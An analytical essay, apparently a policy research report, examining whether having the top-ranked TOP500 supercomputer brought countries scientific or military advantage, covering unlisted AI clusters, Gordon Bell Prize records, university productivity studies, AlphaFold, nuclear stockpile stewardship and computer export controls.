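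Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers submitted their systems. For that to be true, five of their clusters would have to outperform LineShine. At 65 per cent of peak, about what El Capitan and Frontier achieve, matching LineShine takes some 50,000 H100s, so five clusters would need about 250,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world has more than 15 million H100-equivalents (cited in 翁 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算"灵晟"蝉联世界第一*), so the claim is plausible. A company using the newest AI chips would need more of them, because they are slower than the H100 at FP64 arithmetic.

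The companies don't submit because the benchmark has little to offer them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls HPL a distraction for owners of private clusters. Spread over four years, $7 billion of hardware costs about $200,000 an hour, so a run as long as LineShine's would use almost $1 million of machine time, and a good score usually takes many trial runs. A company like xAI can afford that, but it would gain nothing it needs. Lockwood, in *HPC In An AI World*, argues that politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" or "gigawatts", and companies can announce those figures without running a benchmark.

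The rules also discourage owners of AI chips from submitting scores. Software can emulate FP64 arithmetic by splitting each number into several shorter ones, but Lockwood says the TOP500 rejects scores achieved this way even when the answer is accurate enough. This rule affects owners of the newest AI chips most, because those chips are the slowest at FP64.

There are exceptions. Microsoft submitted Eagle and SoftBank submitted CHIE-4, but they are only the machines that these companies chose to show.

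The missing clusters matter more now than they did in 2019. The largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues found for that year was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which was also No. 1 on the TOP500. A ranking by flagship machine was then at least somewhat related to who owned the best AI hardware. Since then the leading company systems have grown 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the government and university share fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. Machines with mixed ownership make up the rest.

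The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so adding a few machines could change the exact shares. The shift towards private ownership is much more certain. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the private share is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Blue Waters

Some laboratories keep their machines off the list because they think it does harm. The best-known case is Blue Waters, a supercomputer that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois opened in 2013. The US National Science Foundation paid for the machine and agreed that NCSA did not have to submit it.

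*Top problems with the TOP500* (Kramer, 2012) explains why Blue Waters is missing. Kramer, then the project's deputy director, complained that some centres had bought badly balanced machines to rank higher, giving up memory and storage for arithmetic speed. For the same money, Blue Waters could have had three to four times its peak speed if NCSA had used only GPU nodes with very little memory. That would almost certainly have put it at the top of the list, but many research teams would have found it very hard to program. He also objected that some owners had listed machines while they were still in the factory, months before scientists could use them.

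NCSA judged Blue Waters by running real applications instead. By January 2013, four large scientific programs had each sustained more than one petaflop/s on it, according to NCSA's *Blue Waters history*.

Nerval's Lobster wrote in *'Blue Waters' Supercomputer Lucky To Exist*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, that Blue Waters would have ranked about third. The post bases this on a peak speed of 11.6 petaflop/s, and the machine's HPL score would have been lower. Its absence made the American total look smaller but did not affect the ranking by flagship, because Titan had already put the United States first in November 2012.

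In November 2025, before LineShine's debut, NCSA and China's national laboratories were still keeping their machines off the list, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The article notes that such centres may well run HPL anyway to check that a new machine works. Kramer thought that many government and industry sites stayed off the list without telling anyone. Because nobody knows how many did, they are a worse problem for a national ranking than the well-documented cases.

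### Fewer new machines

The list is also changing more slowly. In November 2026, 27 of the 500 systems were new, down from 45 a year earlier and by a wide margin the lowest number since the list began in 1993. The total speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4 per cent in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, and one new South Korean machine, ranked 12th, accounted for about two fifths of the increase.

The TOP500's organisers say that growth has moved to "AI factories", large clusters built to train and run AI models (翁, citing the American site Network World). New hardware may be going to companies that don't submit, in which case the world is building plenty of fast machines and the list is missing more of them. Or AI companies may be buying hardware that public laboratories would otherwise have bought, in which case the list correctly shows a slowdown in scientific computing. Shilov (2026), in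 *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, seems to describe both, with AI data centres taking up new hardware while traditional supercomputers become a lower priority.

Public budgets probably matter as well. The Next Platform blamed the weak November 2025 list partly on the cycles in which laboratories fund and replace their machines, and Morgan attributes the long slowdown in supercomputer growth much more to budgets than to technology. A busy list could therefore follow a slow one when several laboratories upgrade together.

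China's count is still shrinking as its old machines drop off the list. It fell from 30 systems in June, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), to 18 in November, so at least 12 of the 27 machines that dropped out were Chinese.

### What a missing machine can tell us

A listed score is good evidence that a country has at least that much computing speed, but the country could have much more. Subtracting one country's minimum from another's is therefore a poor guide to the real gap between them. The table shows how much the comparison between China and the United States depends on which unlisted machines are added to the total HPL speeds on the November 2026 list. It assumes that each unlisted machine would reach 65 per cent of its estimated peak.

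| Machines counted | China (exaflop/s) | United States (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed machines only | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Plus OceanLight and Tianhe-3 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Plus all five unlisted Chinese machines, at a combined peak of 10 exaflop/s | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| The same, plus Colossus as of March 2025 | 8.9 | 16.1 |

The lead changes twice, the second time because of a single American cluster, Colossus. Even if Colossus reached only half the assumed efficiency, the United States would still be ahead in the last row. Adding the other private clusters on both sides would change the totals again, probably by more than all the scientific machines combined.

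When owners normally submit their machines, a machine's absence from the list is evidence that it doesn't exist. Public laboratories in Germany, Italy and Japan regularly enter their best machines, partly because a high rank helps to justify the cost. If Japan had a public scientific computer several times faster than Fugaku, it would probably be on the list. This reasoning doesn't apply to Chinese national laboratories or American AI companies, the owners who matter most when comparing the two leading countries.

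## Did countries with the fastest machines lead in computational science?

The country with the No. 1 machine on the TOP500 has usually won that year's top prize for scientific computing, but a forecaster who predicted the United States every year would have been right almost as often.

The Gordon Bell Prize is the annual award that Strohmaier and colleagues compared with HPL speeds. It is a useful check on the list because a team has to solve a real scientific problem to win it, and because judges have awarded it every year since the list began. *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize*, by Bell, Bailey and colleagues, traces the prize to a dispute in the 1980s over whether thousands of processors could usefully work on one problem. Sceptics pointed out that if 1 per cent of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than 100 times as fast. In 1987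 a team from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States won the first prize with three programs that ran 400 to 600 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one.

The prize partly depends on the list because it rewards programs that make good use of very large machines, so a team without access to one has little chance. Counting prizes is therefore more likely to exaggerate the link between big machines and good science than to understate it. Critics once accused the judges of mechanically picking the fastest run, and the judges responded by sometimes choosing slower runs that solved harder kinds of problem.

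### What the flagships were used for

Japan's Earth Simulator, which led the list from June 2002 to June 2004, has one of the best records of any flagship. Work run on it won five Gordon Bell awards in three years, according to *ACM Gordon Bell Prize Recognizes Top Accomplishments in Running Science Apps* (2016), a list of past winners from the organisers of the SC16 supercomputing conference. The main prize for 2002 went to a simulation of the global atmosphere that ran at 26.58 teraflop/s, 74 per cent of the machine's HPL score, which simulations rarely approach so closely. The Earth Simulator's processors could read memory very quickly relative to their arithmetic speed, which suits climate models.

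The other four awards were for simulations of turbulence, nuclear fusion, earthquakes and the Earth's magnetic field. Japanese climate scientists also used the machine for projections that went into the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. So in the early 2000s, the top-ranked machine gave its country something others lacked. It also helped scientists abroad. Three of the four winners of the 2003 prize, awarded for simulating how seismic waves spread through the Earth, worked at the California Institute of Technology.

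China's first two flagships did much worse by this measure. Tianhe-1A led one list in 2010 and Tianhe-2 led six from 2013 to 2015, but no work done on either machine won the main prize. While Tianhe-2 was No. 1, the prizes went to work on two American machines, Sequoia and Anton 2. The South China Morning Post reported in 2014 that Tianhe-2 was using only about a third of its capacity, and that potential users complained about running costs and a shortage of software. Both Tianhe machines got most of their speed from accelerator chips, and scientists had to rewrite their programs to use them.

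A supercomputer can be busy without winning a prize, though, because it may spend its time on thousands of ordinary jobs that wouldn't win one. The American flagships Roadrunner and Titan never won the main prize either.

Sunway TaihuLight, China's next flagship, reached No. 1 in June 2016, and a simulation run on it won that year's Gordon Bell Prize. Three of the six finalists had used the machine. The winning team simulated the atmosphere on a grid with points half a kilometre apart, which meant solving for 770 billion unknowns, and covered roughly a month of weather per day of computing. The program used all 10 million or so cores but reached only 7.95 petaflop/s, about 9 per cent of the machine's HPL score. Bell and colleagues call programming the Sunway a significant technical challenge, though low speeds are also typical of grid simulations.

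In 2017 the Gordon Bell Prize again went to work done on TaihuLight, this time an earthquake simulation that ran at 18.9 petaflop/s, according to *Gorden Bell*, an unsigned online table of recent winners. China had a No. 1 machine in both 2014 and 2016, with its own scientists and a similar budget each time, but it won the prizes only with the second machine. One likely reason is that by then more Chinese teams knew how to program such computers.

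Japan's Fugaku ranked first from June 2020 to November 2021, and its best-known work was on COVID-19. A Japanese team used it to simulate how droplets carrying the virus spread indoors, and won a special Gordon Bell Prize for pandemic research in 2021. A group at Kyoto University simulated how about 2,000 existing drugs would bind to one of the virus's proteins. The droplet work could clearly inform advice on masks and ventilation. The drug screen was less useful, since the medicines doctors came to rely on, such as dexamethasone and Paxlovid, did not come from it. The first special prize, in 2020, went to a team that used every GPU on the American machine Summit to simulate the coronavirus, according to NVIDIA, which made the GPUs.

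Work run on Fugaku also missed the main prize in both years that the machine was No. 1 in November. The prize went to a molecular simulation on Summit in 2020 and to work run on China's unlisted OceanLight in 2021. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua researchers awarded 2021 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* describes a 14-member team that simulated a random quantum circuit, the kind of task that Google had used to argue that its quantum processor could beat any ordinary supercomputer. The team reported a simulation time of 304 seconds. Dmitry Liakh, who had simulated Google's experiment on Summit, told The Next Platform that the team got its speed by leaving out key elements of the simulation. The 2022 winner, a simulation of particle accelerators, ran on Fugaku, Summit, Perlmutter and Frontier.

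Frontier, the American machine that ranked first from 2022 to 2024, was the main computer behind three Gordon Bell Prizes in a row. insideHPC's *Frontier supercomputer* (2022) notes that engineers were still tuning Frontier when it won the first. The 2024 winners, from Australia and the United States, calculated the motion of biological molecules from quantum mechanics at 1.007 exaflop/s in FP64, 59 per cent of peak. That was more than double the HPL score of Fugaku, the previous No. 1, on a problem that scientists already wanted to solve.

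### LineShine and the 2026 prize

Outsiders first learned much of what they know about LineShine from scientists competing for the prize. Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026) says journalists had been describing its design for a few months before it entered the list, because some teams had posted their submissions online. The published runs include the brain simulation in *CerebroSim*, a quantum-mechanical simulation of 100 million atoms, and a simulation of magnetic skyrmions, tiny whirls of magnetism that might one day store data. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) reports using up to 20,480 of the machine's 22,680 nodes.

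The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced on November 19 that a ten-member Chinese team had won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize (Swayne, 2026, *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*). The team modelled the electrons in the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster that includes iron and molybdenum atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. The calculation is hard because the electrons strongly affect one another, so the number of arrangements to consider grows very quickly with the number of electrons. Researchers often cite it as a problem where quantum computers might beat ordinary ones.

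On 20,480 LineShine nodes, the program reached 1.456 exaflop/s in FP64, or 58.9 per cent of those nodes' peak. The machine gets most of its speed from its matrix units, so the team must have expressed most of the work as matrix multiplication. The result shows the strengths of LineShine's design better than the brain simulation, which ran at about 1 per cent of peak.

It is less clear how much the run added to chemistry. The ACM credits the team with the first exascale solution on an ordinary computer, not the first solution overall. Ten months earlier, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) had already predicted the lowest energy of a widely used model of the cluster, with an estimated error small enough to be useful to chemists. That calculation relied on extrapolation, and the paper's discussion suggests that simpler methods may be enough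 for realistic versions of the problem. The Chinese team also went beyond the cluster's resting state to the intermediate states it passes through during the reaction, according to 赵 (2026) in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily.

The team tuned its program for two machines, and the second is missing from the top of the TOP500. The paper calls it only "China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer". 赵 identifies it, from its maker's announcement and other public information, as Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips. 赵 (2026) reports in a companion article, *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, that the team used Sugon 8000 throughout the project's development. Sugon 8000 also ran a Chinese company's weather model that was a finalist for a separate climate prize. The model simulated almost 206 days of global weather per day of computing, with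 grid points 1.5 kilometres apart.

According to the article, the model beat two international benchmarks on several measures. One comes from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction and the other from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments support. No European machine has ever led the TOP500. Japan and China used their flagship machines for celebrated simulations of the atmosphere, but a Chinese company trying to impress weather forecasters in 2026 still compares its model with an American one and a European one.

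### Do the prizes follow the No. 1 place?

The table groups the 34 years from 1993 to 2026 by the country that led the November TOP500, which comes out at about the time of the prize. It shows whether the machine behind each year's main prize was in that country. For years with several prizes, it counts the one for performance.

| Country at No. 1 in November | Years | Its own machine won | Another country's machine won |
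|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 14 | 4 (Japan in 2000, 2001, 2004 and 2012) |
| Japan | 9 | 5 | 4 (United States in 1993, 1994 and 2020; China in 2021) |
| China | 7 | 3 | 4 (United States in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2015) |
| Total | 34 | 22 | 12 |

The prize-winning machine and the No. 1 machine were from the same country in 22 of 34 years. If the two were unrelated, and each country had still led the list and won prizes as often as it did, we would expect a match in about 14 years. So the No. 1 ranking does give some information about which country's machine wins. But American machines won in 21 years, so always guessing the United States would have been right in only one year fewer.

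Using one November's list to forecast the next year's prize gives the same result. These forecasts are right 21 times out of 33, and always guessing the United States is right 20 times. If China had submitted OceanLight and led the list in November 2021, the match in the table would rise to 23 of 34.

The link looks stronger for individual machines than for countries. In 27 of the 34 years, the team that won the Gordon Bell Prize used a machine that was then, or had previously been, No. 1 on the TOP500 list. Bell and colleagues compare the winners up to 2016 with the list and find that the prize lags it by at most a couple of years. The delay makes sense because adapting a program to a new computer takes time. Japan's Earth Simulator and K computer won their last prizes in 2004 and 2012, each just after losing first place.

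The exceptions include the 2000 and 2001 prizes, which went to Japanese machines built for one kind of simulation. One of them, the University of Tokyo's GRAPE-6, calculated the gravitational forces between stars and little else. In 2001 it simulated black holes at 11.55 teraflop/s, when the No. 1 machine, ASCI White, reached 7.23 on HPL. Anton 2, which won in 2014, was a similarly specialized machine that the private American company D. E. Shaw Research built to simulate molecules. It simulated a standard test molecule 180 times as fast as any general-purpose supercomputer. HPL rankings don't measure how fast a machine runs these specialized simulations.

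A strong prize record takes programming effort as well as hardware. Bell and colleagues write that many, if not most, entrants adapted their research to improve their chances of winning. One 2006 winner said that preparing the entry raised his program's speed from about 195 to 207 teraflop/s, a gain his team would probably not have pursued just for its usual users. A country that cares about prizes can therefore win more of them without its science improving by the same amount.

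### Does computing make researchers more productive?

Prizes cover only a few extraordinary runs. Economists have compared universities to find out whether computing helps ordinary research. The best-known study, *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014), divided 212 American institutions from a National Research Council survey into those that had owned a machine on the TOP500 ("haves") and those that had not ("have-nots").

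The study then estimated how efficiently each department turned its resources into research. The departments that produce the most with given resources define the frontier, so the method doesn't need to assume a formula linking resources to research. A department that produces 50 papers a year when the frontier for its resources is 100 is 50 per cent efficient. The study tested whether departments at the "haves" were closer to the frontier on average than the others.

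In some fields they did. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments at the "haves" were twice as efficient as those at the "have-nots", and civil engineering departments had a 35 per cent advantage. Physics gained less. Apon and colleagues found no advantage in computer science, economics or English, and mixed results in biology.

This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the computers themselves were helping, because chemists and engineers run large simulations and English scholars don't. If the whole difference came from rich universities being better at everything, economics and English should have benefited too.

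The paper's abstract also lists history among the fields that gained, although HPCwire's account mentions evolutionary biology instead. Few historians need a supercomputer, so if the history result is right, the comparison must be picking up something besides computing, and that factor could also explain part of the effect in chemistry.

The most obvious alternative explanation is reverse causation. A university with an excellent chemistry department wins more grants and can use them to buy a supercomputer, in which case the department was productive before the machine arrived. The study measures efficiency rather than total output, which accounts for differences in size but doesn't establish the direction of causation.

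An earlier study by Apon partly addresses this problem by comparing each university with its own past. University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* reports that institutions that invested in TOP500 machines later published more and won more National Science Foundation funding than their historical average. The gains disappeared after about two years without further investment. This is some evidence for a real effect, since a university's lasting reputation can't explain changes in its own results over time. But an expanding university may hire scientists and buy computers in the same year, and a university in financial trouble may cut both.

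A stronger design, called difference-in-differences, compares the change at universities that open a computing centre with the change over the same period at universities that don't. Anything that affects all universities equally then cancels out. Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, apply this method to university computing platforms, which they believe raise research efficiency. The method assumes that the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, which would be false if universities bought computers because they were already growing. A lottery for computing time would be better still, because chance would decide who got access.

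The TOP500 has also become less useful as a stand-in for a university's computing capacity, according to *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (2025), which extends this line of work from Purdue University alone to more American research universities. Smith et al. (2025) complain that many university computing centres take the value of their own work on faith.

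Much less research compares countries. In *Impacts of academic R&D on high-tech manufacturing products*, Le and Tang studied whether academic research helped high-tech manufacturing grow in 28 developed and emerging economies from 1991 to 2005. They thought ordinary figures for research spending were too general to answer this, so they used each country's supercomputer capacity as a proxy for its investment in high-tech research, and found that it worked well.

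Countries that are serious about advanced research buy supercomputers along with laboratories and much else, so computing capacity reflects all of that investment. This result doesn't show that supercomputers make economies grow. The study also uses total capacity, so it provides little evidence about the effect of having the fastest machine. A country with twenty good machines and none in the top five could score very well.

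### Access and ownership

The university studies support the view that researchers with suitable computers get more done. They are not enough to show that having the single fastest machine makes a nation lead in science, because scientists can often use machines their country doesn't own.

OLCF's *Four Teams Using ORNL's Summit Supercomputer Named Finalists* (2020) describes the computing centre at Oak Ridge, home to Summit and Frontier, as open to scientists around the world. By then, 25 finalists and eight winners of the Gordon Bell Prize had used its machines, including the 2019 winners from ETH Zürich in Switzerland. In 2013 a Swiss and German team won with a simulation of collapsing bubbles on Sequoia, another American machine. Switzerland has never had a No. 1 machine, but its scientists have won the prize using American computers.

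The count above treats the 2013 and 2019 prizes as American because the machines were American. A count of where good computational scientists work would have to give Switzerland at least part of the credit. In the university studies, the "have-nots" could apply for time at national centres, so the gap between the two groups probably understates what a researcher would lose with no access at all.

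A country that relies on another's machine can lose access to it, and Chinese centres under American sanctions had good reason to build their own. Scientists may also get more time and better technical help on a domestic machine. But these are reasons to have enough computing, which a country can have with the tenth-fastest machine in the world. Moving from tenth to first mainly helps the few teams whose problems are large enough to use the whole machine.

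### AlphaFold

One of the most important results in computational science since 2020 did not need a national flagship supercomputer. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the London company DeepMind, predicts the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of smaller molecules in its chain. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and biologists had tried to predict it for half a century. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won a blind prediction contest by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind later published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the American biochemist David Baker.

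Researchers had long used supercomputers to study proteins. IBM started the Blue Gene project in 1999 partly to simulate how proteins fold, and the project's BlueGene/L led the TOP500 for seven lists. Teams using it won four Gordon Bell awards, three for simulating metals and one for simulating the force between quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Protein-folding simulations calculate the forces on every atom over a huge number of tiny steps. AlphaFold instead learned patterns from proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured, and used almost none of the physics of folding.

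Several dozen countries had a computer big enough to train AlphaFold. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that they trained it for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, an AI chip. By Google's specifications, those chips have a combined low-precision peak of about 6.7 petaflop/s. Fugaku, which led the TOP500 at the time, reached 2.0 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, about 300 times as much.

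DeepMind must have used far more computing on failed experiments than on AlphaFold's final training run, and access to Google's chips surely made those experiments easier. AlphaFold also depended on a public database of protein structures that scientists had spent decades and a great deal of government money collecting. It shows that a good method and good data can be worth more than a machine hundreds of times as fast, at least in a field where the old method took a great deal of computing, but it doesn't show that computing is unimportant.

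Neither the TOP500 nor the Gordon Bell count would have predicted DeepMind's result. Its chips weren't on the list, and Bell and colleagues noted with regret in 2017 that no prize had ever gone to work done on the big companies' clouds. It is also unclear which country should get the credit. Most of the researchers were in London, and Britain has never had a No. 1 machine, but the parent company was American.

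## Did faster computers bring military advantage?

Faster computers have mostly helped countries that already had the test data, software, engineers and factories to use them. A country gets a better weapon, or gets one earlier, mainly by adding more of whichever input is scarcest. Computing speed has sometimes been the scarcest input, but less often than governments have implied when buying supercomputers or restricting their sale.

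### Nuclear weapons without testing

The designers of the first nuclear weapons used mechanical calculators. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) point out in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, that these were enough for both early designs: the gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and the implosion bomb, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. They thought people with the right expertise could design such bombs again without any computer, though a personal computer would make it much easier.

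Later designers relied heavily on computers, but they could always check an answer by exploding the weapon. Those tests ended on September 23, 1992, when the United States carried out its 1,054th and last nuclear test, according to C4ISRNET's *How US nuclear testing moratorium launched a supercomputing revolution* (2022).

The timing was awkward because the weapons were getting old. The laboratories had usually replaced each type at the end of its design life, so nobody had much experience with old ones. Plutonium slowly decays and leaves tiny bubbles of helium in the metal, which can change its strength and how it compresses. The government still needed a yearly report on whether the weapons would work. It adopted stockpile stewardship, which combines simulation with laboratory experiments, and in 1995 it started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to provide the computers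 and software.

The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), an official history, says the laboratories calculated that they needed 100 teraflop/s, about 10,000 times what they had, to begin moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional simulations. A two-dimensional simulation treats the weapon as symmetrical around an axis, so it can't properly represent a flaw on one side. In three dimensions, halving the distance between grid points gives eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. By that rule, a machine 10,000 times as fast can make the grid only ten times as fine.

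ASCI Red passed one teraflop/s in 1996, and ASCI Purple reached 100 teraflop/s in 2005. Roadrunner, installed in 2008, was the first machine that could routinely run finely detailed three-dimensional simulations of a whole weapon.

Machines bought by ASCI and its successor programme, from ASCI Red to El Capitan, headed 24 of the 38 TOP500 lists that the United States has led. Much of American leadership in supercomputing was therefore a by-product of the decision to stop testing nuclear weapons.

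The Department of Energy credits simulation with keeping weapons in service, some of them 40 years old, without a nuclear test. This is the programme's own account, and only a nuclear test, which the programme exists to avoid, could settle whether it is right. Outside evidence covers only parts of the problem. Engineers used simulation to fit a new version of the B61 bomb to the F-35 fighter before they had an F-35, and later flight tests matched the predictions. Those tests checked how the bomb flies and how its parts hold up, but not how it explodes.

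### Why speed cannot replace tests

When ASCI began, simulations of materials under extreme conditions contained what the Department of Energy calls "fudge" factors, numbers that scientists adjusted until the simulation matched an experiment. A model tuned this way can extend a trend, but it is unreliable for conditions nobody has observed. Weapons scientists now reduce the problem by using the same values to simulate many old tests, rather than adjusting them for each one. The United States can do this unusually well because it has data from more than 1,000 explosions of many kinds.

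A country with few tests is in a much weaker position. Suppose it has data from six relevant tests, but its model contains ten uncertain quantities. Many combinations of values will match all six results and still give different predictions for a new design. A faster computer can calculate each prediction more precisely, but it can't determine which one is right.

Laboratory experiments can narrow the choice. The United States built several large facilities for these experiments, including lasers that briefly create some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion and X-ray machines that photograph mock weapons as they implode. None fully replaces a nuclear test.

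Goodman and colleagues concluded that test data mattered more than fast computers. No computer of their time could simulate a nuclear weapon from fundamental physics alone, so every weapons program relied partly on measurements. They rated computers in Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), an export-control unit roughly equal to a million FLOP/s. They thought a country designing its second generation of weapons would need at least 1,500 Mtops, but that without tests even the fastest computer available would probably not be enough.

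*Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, summarises a 1998 Department of Energy study of what different countries would gain from faster computers. China stood to gain most, especially under a nuclear test ban. Russia would gain less than China because it had already tested so much. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers in the 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops range because both had tested nuclear weapons that May. A new nuclear state could probably build only simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate.

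Faster computers were most useful to a country that had run enough nuclear tests to build a model on but too few to be confident without one. China had carried out 45 tests by the time it stopped in 1996.

The United States had more test data than any other country but still spent heavily on computers, partly because it chose to keep complicated old warheads and certify them by simulation. Goodman and colleagues note that other countries could maintain their weapons in simpler ways that need far less computing. For example, a country that regularly rebuilds its warheads to the original design has fewer questions to answer about ageing.

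China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, has sought better chips. Abachy's *China nuclear weapons developer bought US chips despite ban* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that the academy had bought Intel and Nvidia chips for a laboratory that studies fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions. At least 34 of the academy's papers over a decade mentioned American chips, and at least seven had possible uses in maintaining nuclear weapons. These findings fit the 1998 forecast, but they don't show how much the weapons improved.

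### How much speed did each weapon need?

*Building on the Basics* asked what an adversary would be unable to do if the United States refused to sell it fast computers. Its method has two steps:

1. Find the slowest computer on which engineers could still do a job usefully. This is often far slower than the one they actually used.
2. Compare that minimum with the fastest computer that a foreign buyer could get whatever the rules said. Goodman and colleagues put this at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995.

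Export controls on computers can block only jobs that need a more powerful machine than those on the open market. Those machines improve every year, while the computing power a given job needs stays the same or falls as programs get better, so every existing job eventually becomes possible on a computer that anyone can buy.

| Job | Computer used (Mtops) | Estimated minimum (Mtops) | Possible on a freely obtainable computer in 1995? |
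|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Designing a rival to the B-2 stealth bomber | 189 | 189 | Yes |
| Designing the F-22 fighter | 958 | probably 189 | Yes |
| Designing a candidate for a new strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 | Yes |
| Tracking sea-skimming missiles from a ship | 8,980 (in development) | 7,400 | No |
| Forecasting weather on a 45 km grid | 10,625 | about 10,000 | No |
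| Modelling noise from submarines in shallow water | 21,125 | 21,125 | No |

The computer in the last row, a Cray C916, was one of the most powerful machines of its day. A single Nvidia H100 is about 3,000 times as fast.

The aircraft results surprised people who credited stealth to supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues argue that computing held potential rivals back less than other things did, such as making and using advanced composite materials. They also attribute the F-117A's flat panels to the radar frequencies it had to avoid, rejecting the popular story that computers of the time couldn't handle curves. But they write that Lockheed designed the aircraft between 1978 and 1980 on an IBM 3090, which IBM did not announce until 1985. Their figure for the computer used is therefore probably wrong, though the estimated minimum, which comes from senior Lockheed scientists, may still be right.

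Submarine design is the study's clearest example of work limited by computing power. One simulation of how sound travels through a submarine's structure and into the water took 10 to 20 hours on a Cray C916, and designers had to run it at least 2,000 times, which would take one machine two to five years of continuous running. The same runs would have taken a decade or two on the fastest freely obtainable computer, and the program ran very inefficiently when split among many processors. Even with enough computing power, a rival would also have needed advanced materials and computer-controlled machine tools to build the submarine.

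More than two thirds of the conventional weapons projects with usable data could run on computers that the United States had no practical way to control. Codebreaking had long been a main argument for restrictions, but it was no longer a good one, because the simplest attack tries every possible key, and a codebreaker can divide the keys among as many cheap computers as are available.

These minimums are rough. The team had about three months, and engineers were not used to stating the least computing power they needed. For most of the roughly 700 Pentagon applications, the study had to rely on a database that recorded how much people used or wanted rather than how much they needed.

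Minimum computing requirements also leave out the value of time. Goodman and colleagues say that most conventional weapons projects could run on slower machines if nobody was in a hurry. Armed forces usually are in a hurry, and getting a fighter five years late is a military loss. The study therefore probably understates the value of faster computers, even if it is right about what is possible on slower ones.

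In a companion report with the same main title, *Export Controls*, GAO criticized the study for offering too little evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and for not examining how particular countries might use them. The Department of Commerce told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, while the Pentagon listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare. Both can be right, because computers can be essential to modern warfare and still be easy to get.

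In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the 1995 study that officials had used to set the legal speed limits for computer exports. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* found the case for controls weaker than before. Important military uses were plentiful, but it was much harder to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that would be seriously delayed without computers whose export could be controlled.

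### Hypersonic missiles

The strongest later case that faster computers bring military advantage concerns China's hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre to avoid defences. In April 2021 a Washington Post article, republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), described a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), a military facility in south-western China. The supercomputer used processors from Phytium, a Chinese company whose chips were made in Taiwan.

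Iain Boyd, a hypersonics researcher at the university, said such work needs a supercomputer because designers have to analyse hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. Testing them all physically would be too slow and expensive. Without supercomputers, Boyd said, the job could take a decade.

No published calculation links the Chinese programme's computer to a particular missile. CARDC scientists published papers in 2018 and 2019 reporting calculations on Phytium chips, but the papers don't discuss hypersonic weapons. The connection to those weapons comes from former American officials and from analysts, many of them anonymous. It is a reasonable inference about a military aerodynamics centre that has 18 wind tunnels and is run by a major general.

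The day before the article appeared, the US government had added Phytium and six other Chinese organisations to the Entity List. The others were two chip designers and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The Department of Commerce said in *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) that they were involved in building supercomputers used by China's military, its military modernisation efforts "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The announcement does not specify which organisation did what and gives no evidence about any of them. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said supercomputing was vital for many, perhaps almost all, modern weapons, which is a broader claim than the 1995 study would support.

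Later that year China sent a hypersonic vehicle around the Earth, alarming American officials. The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* says the vehicle's designers may have used computers with Phytium chips to model it, but this is also a guess.

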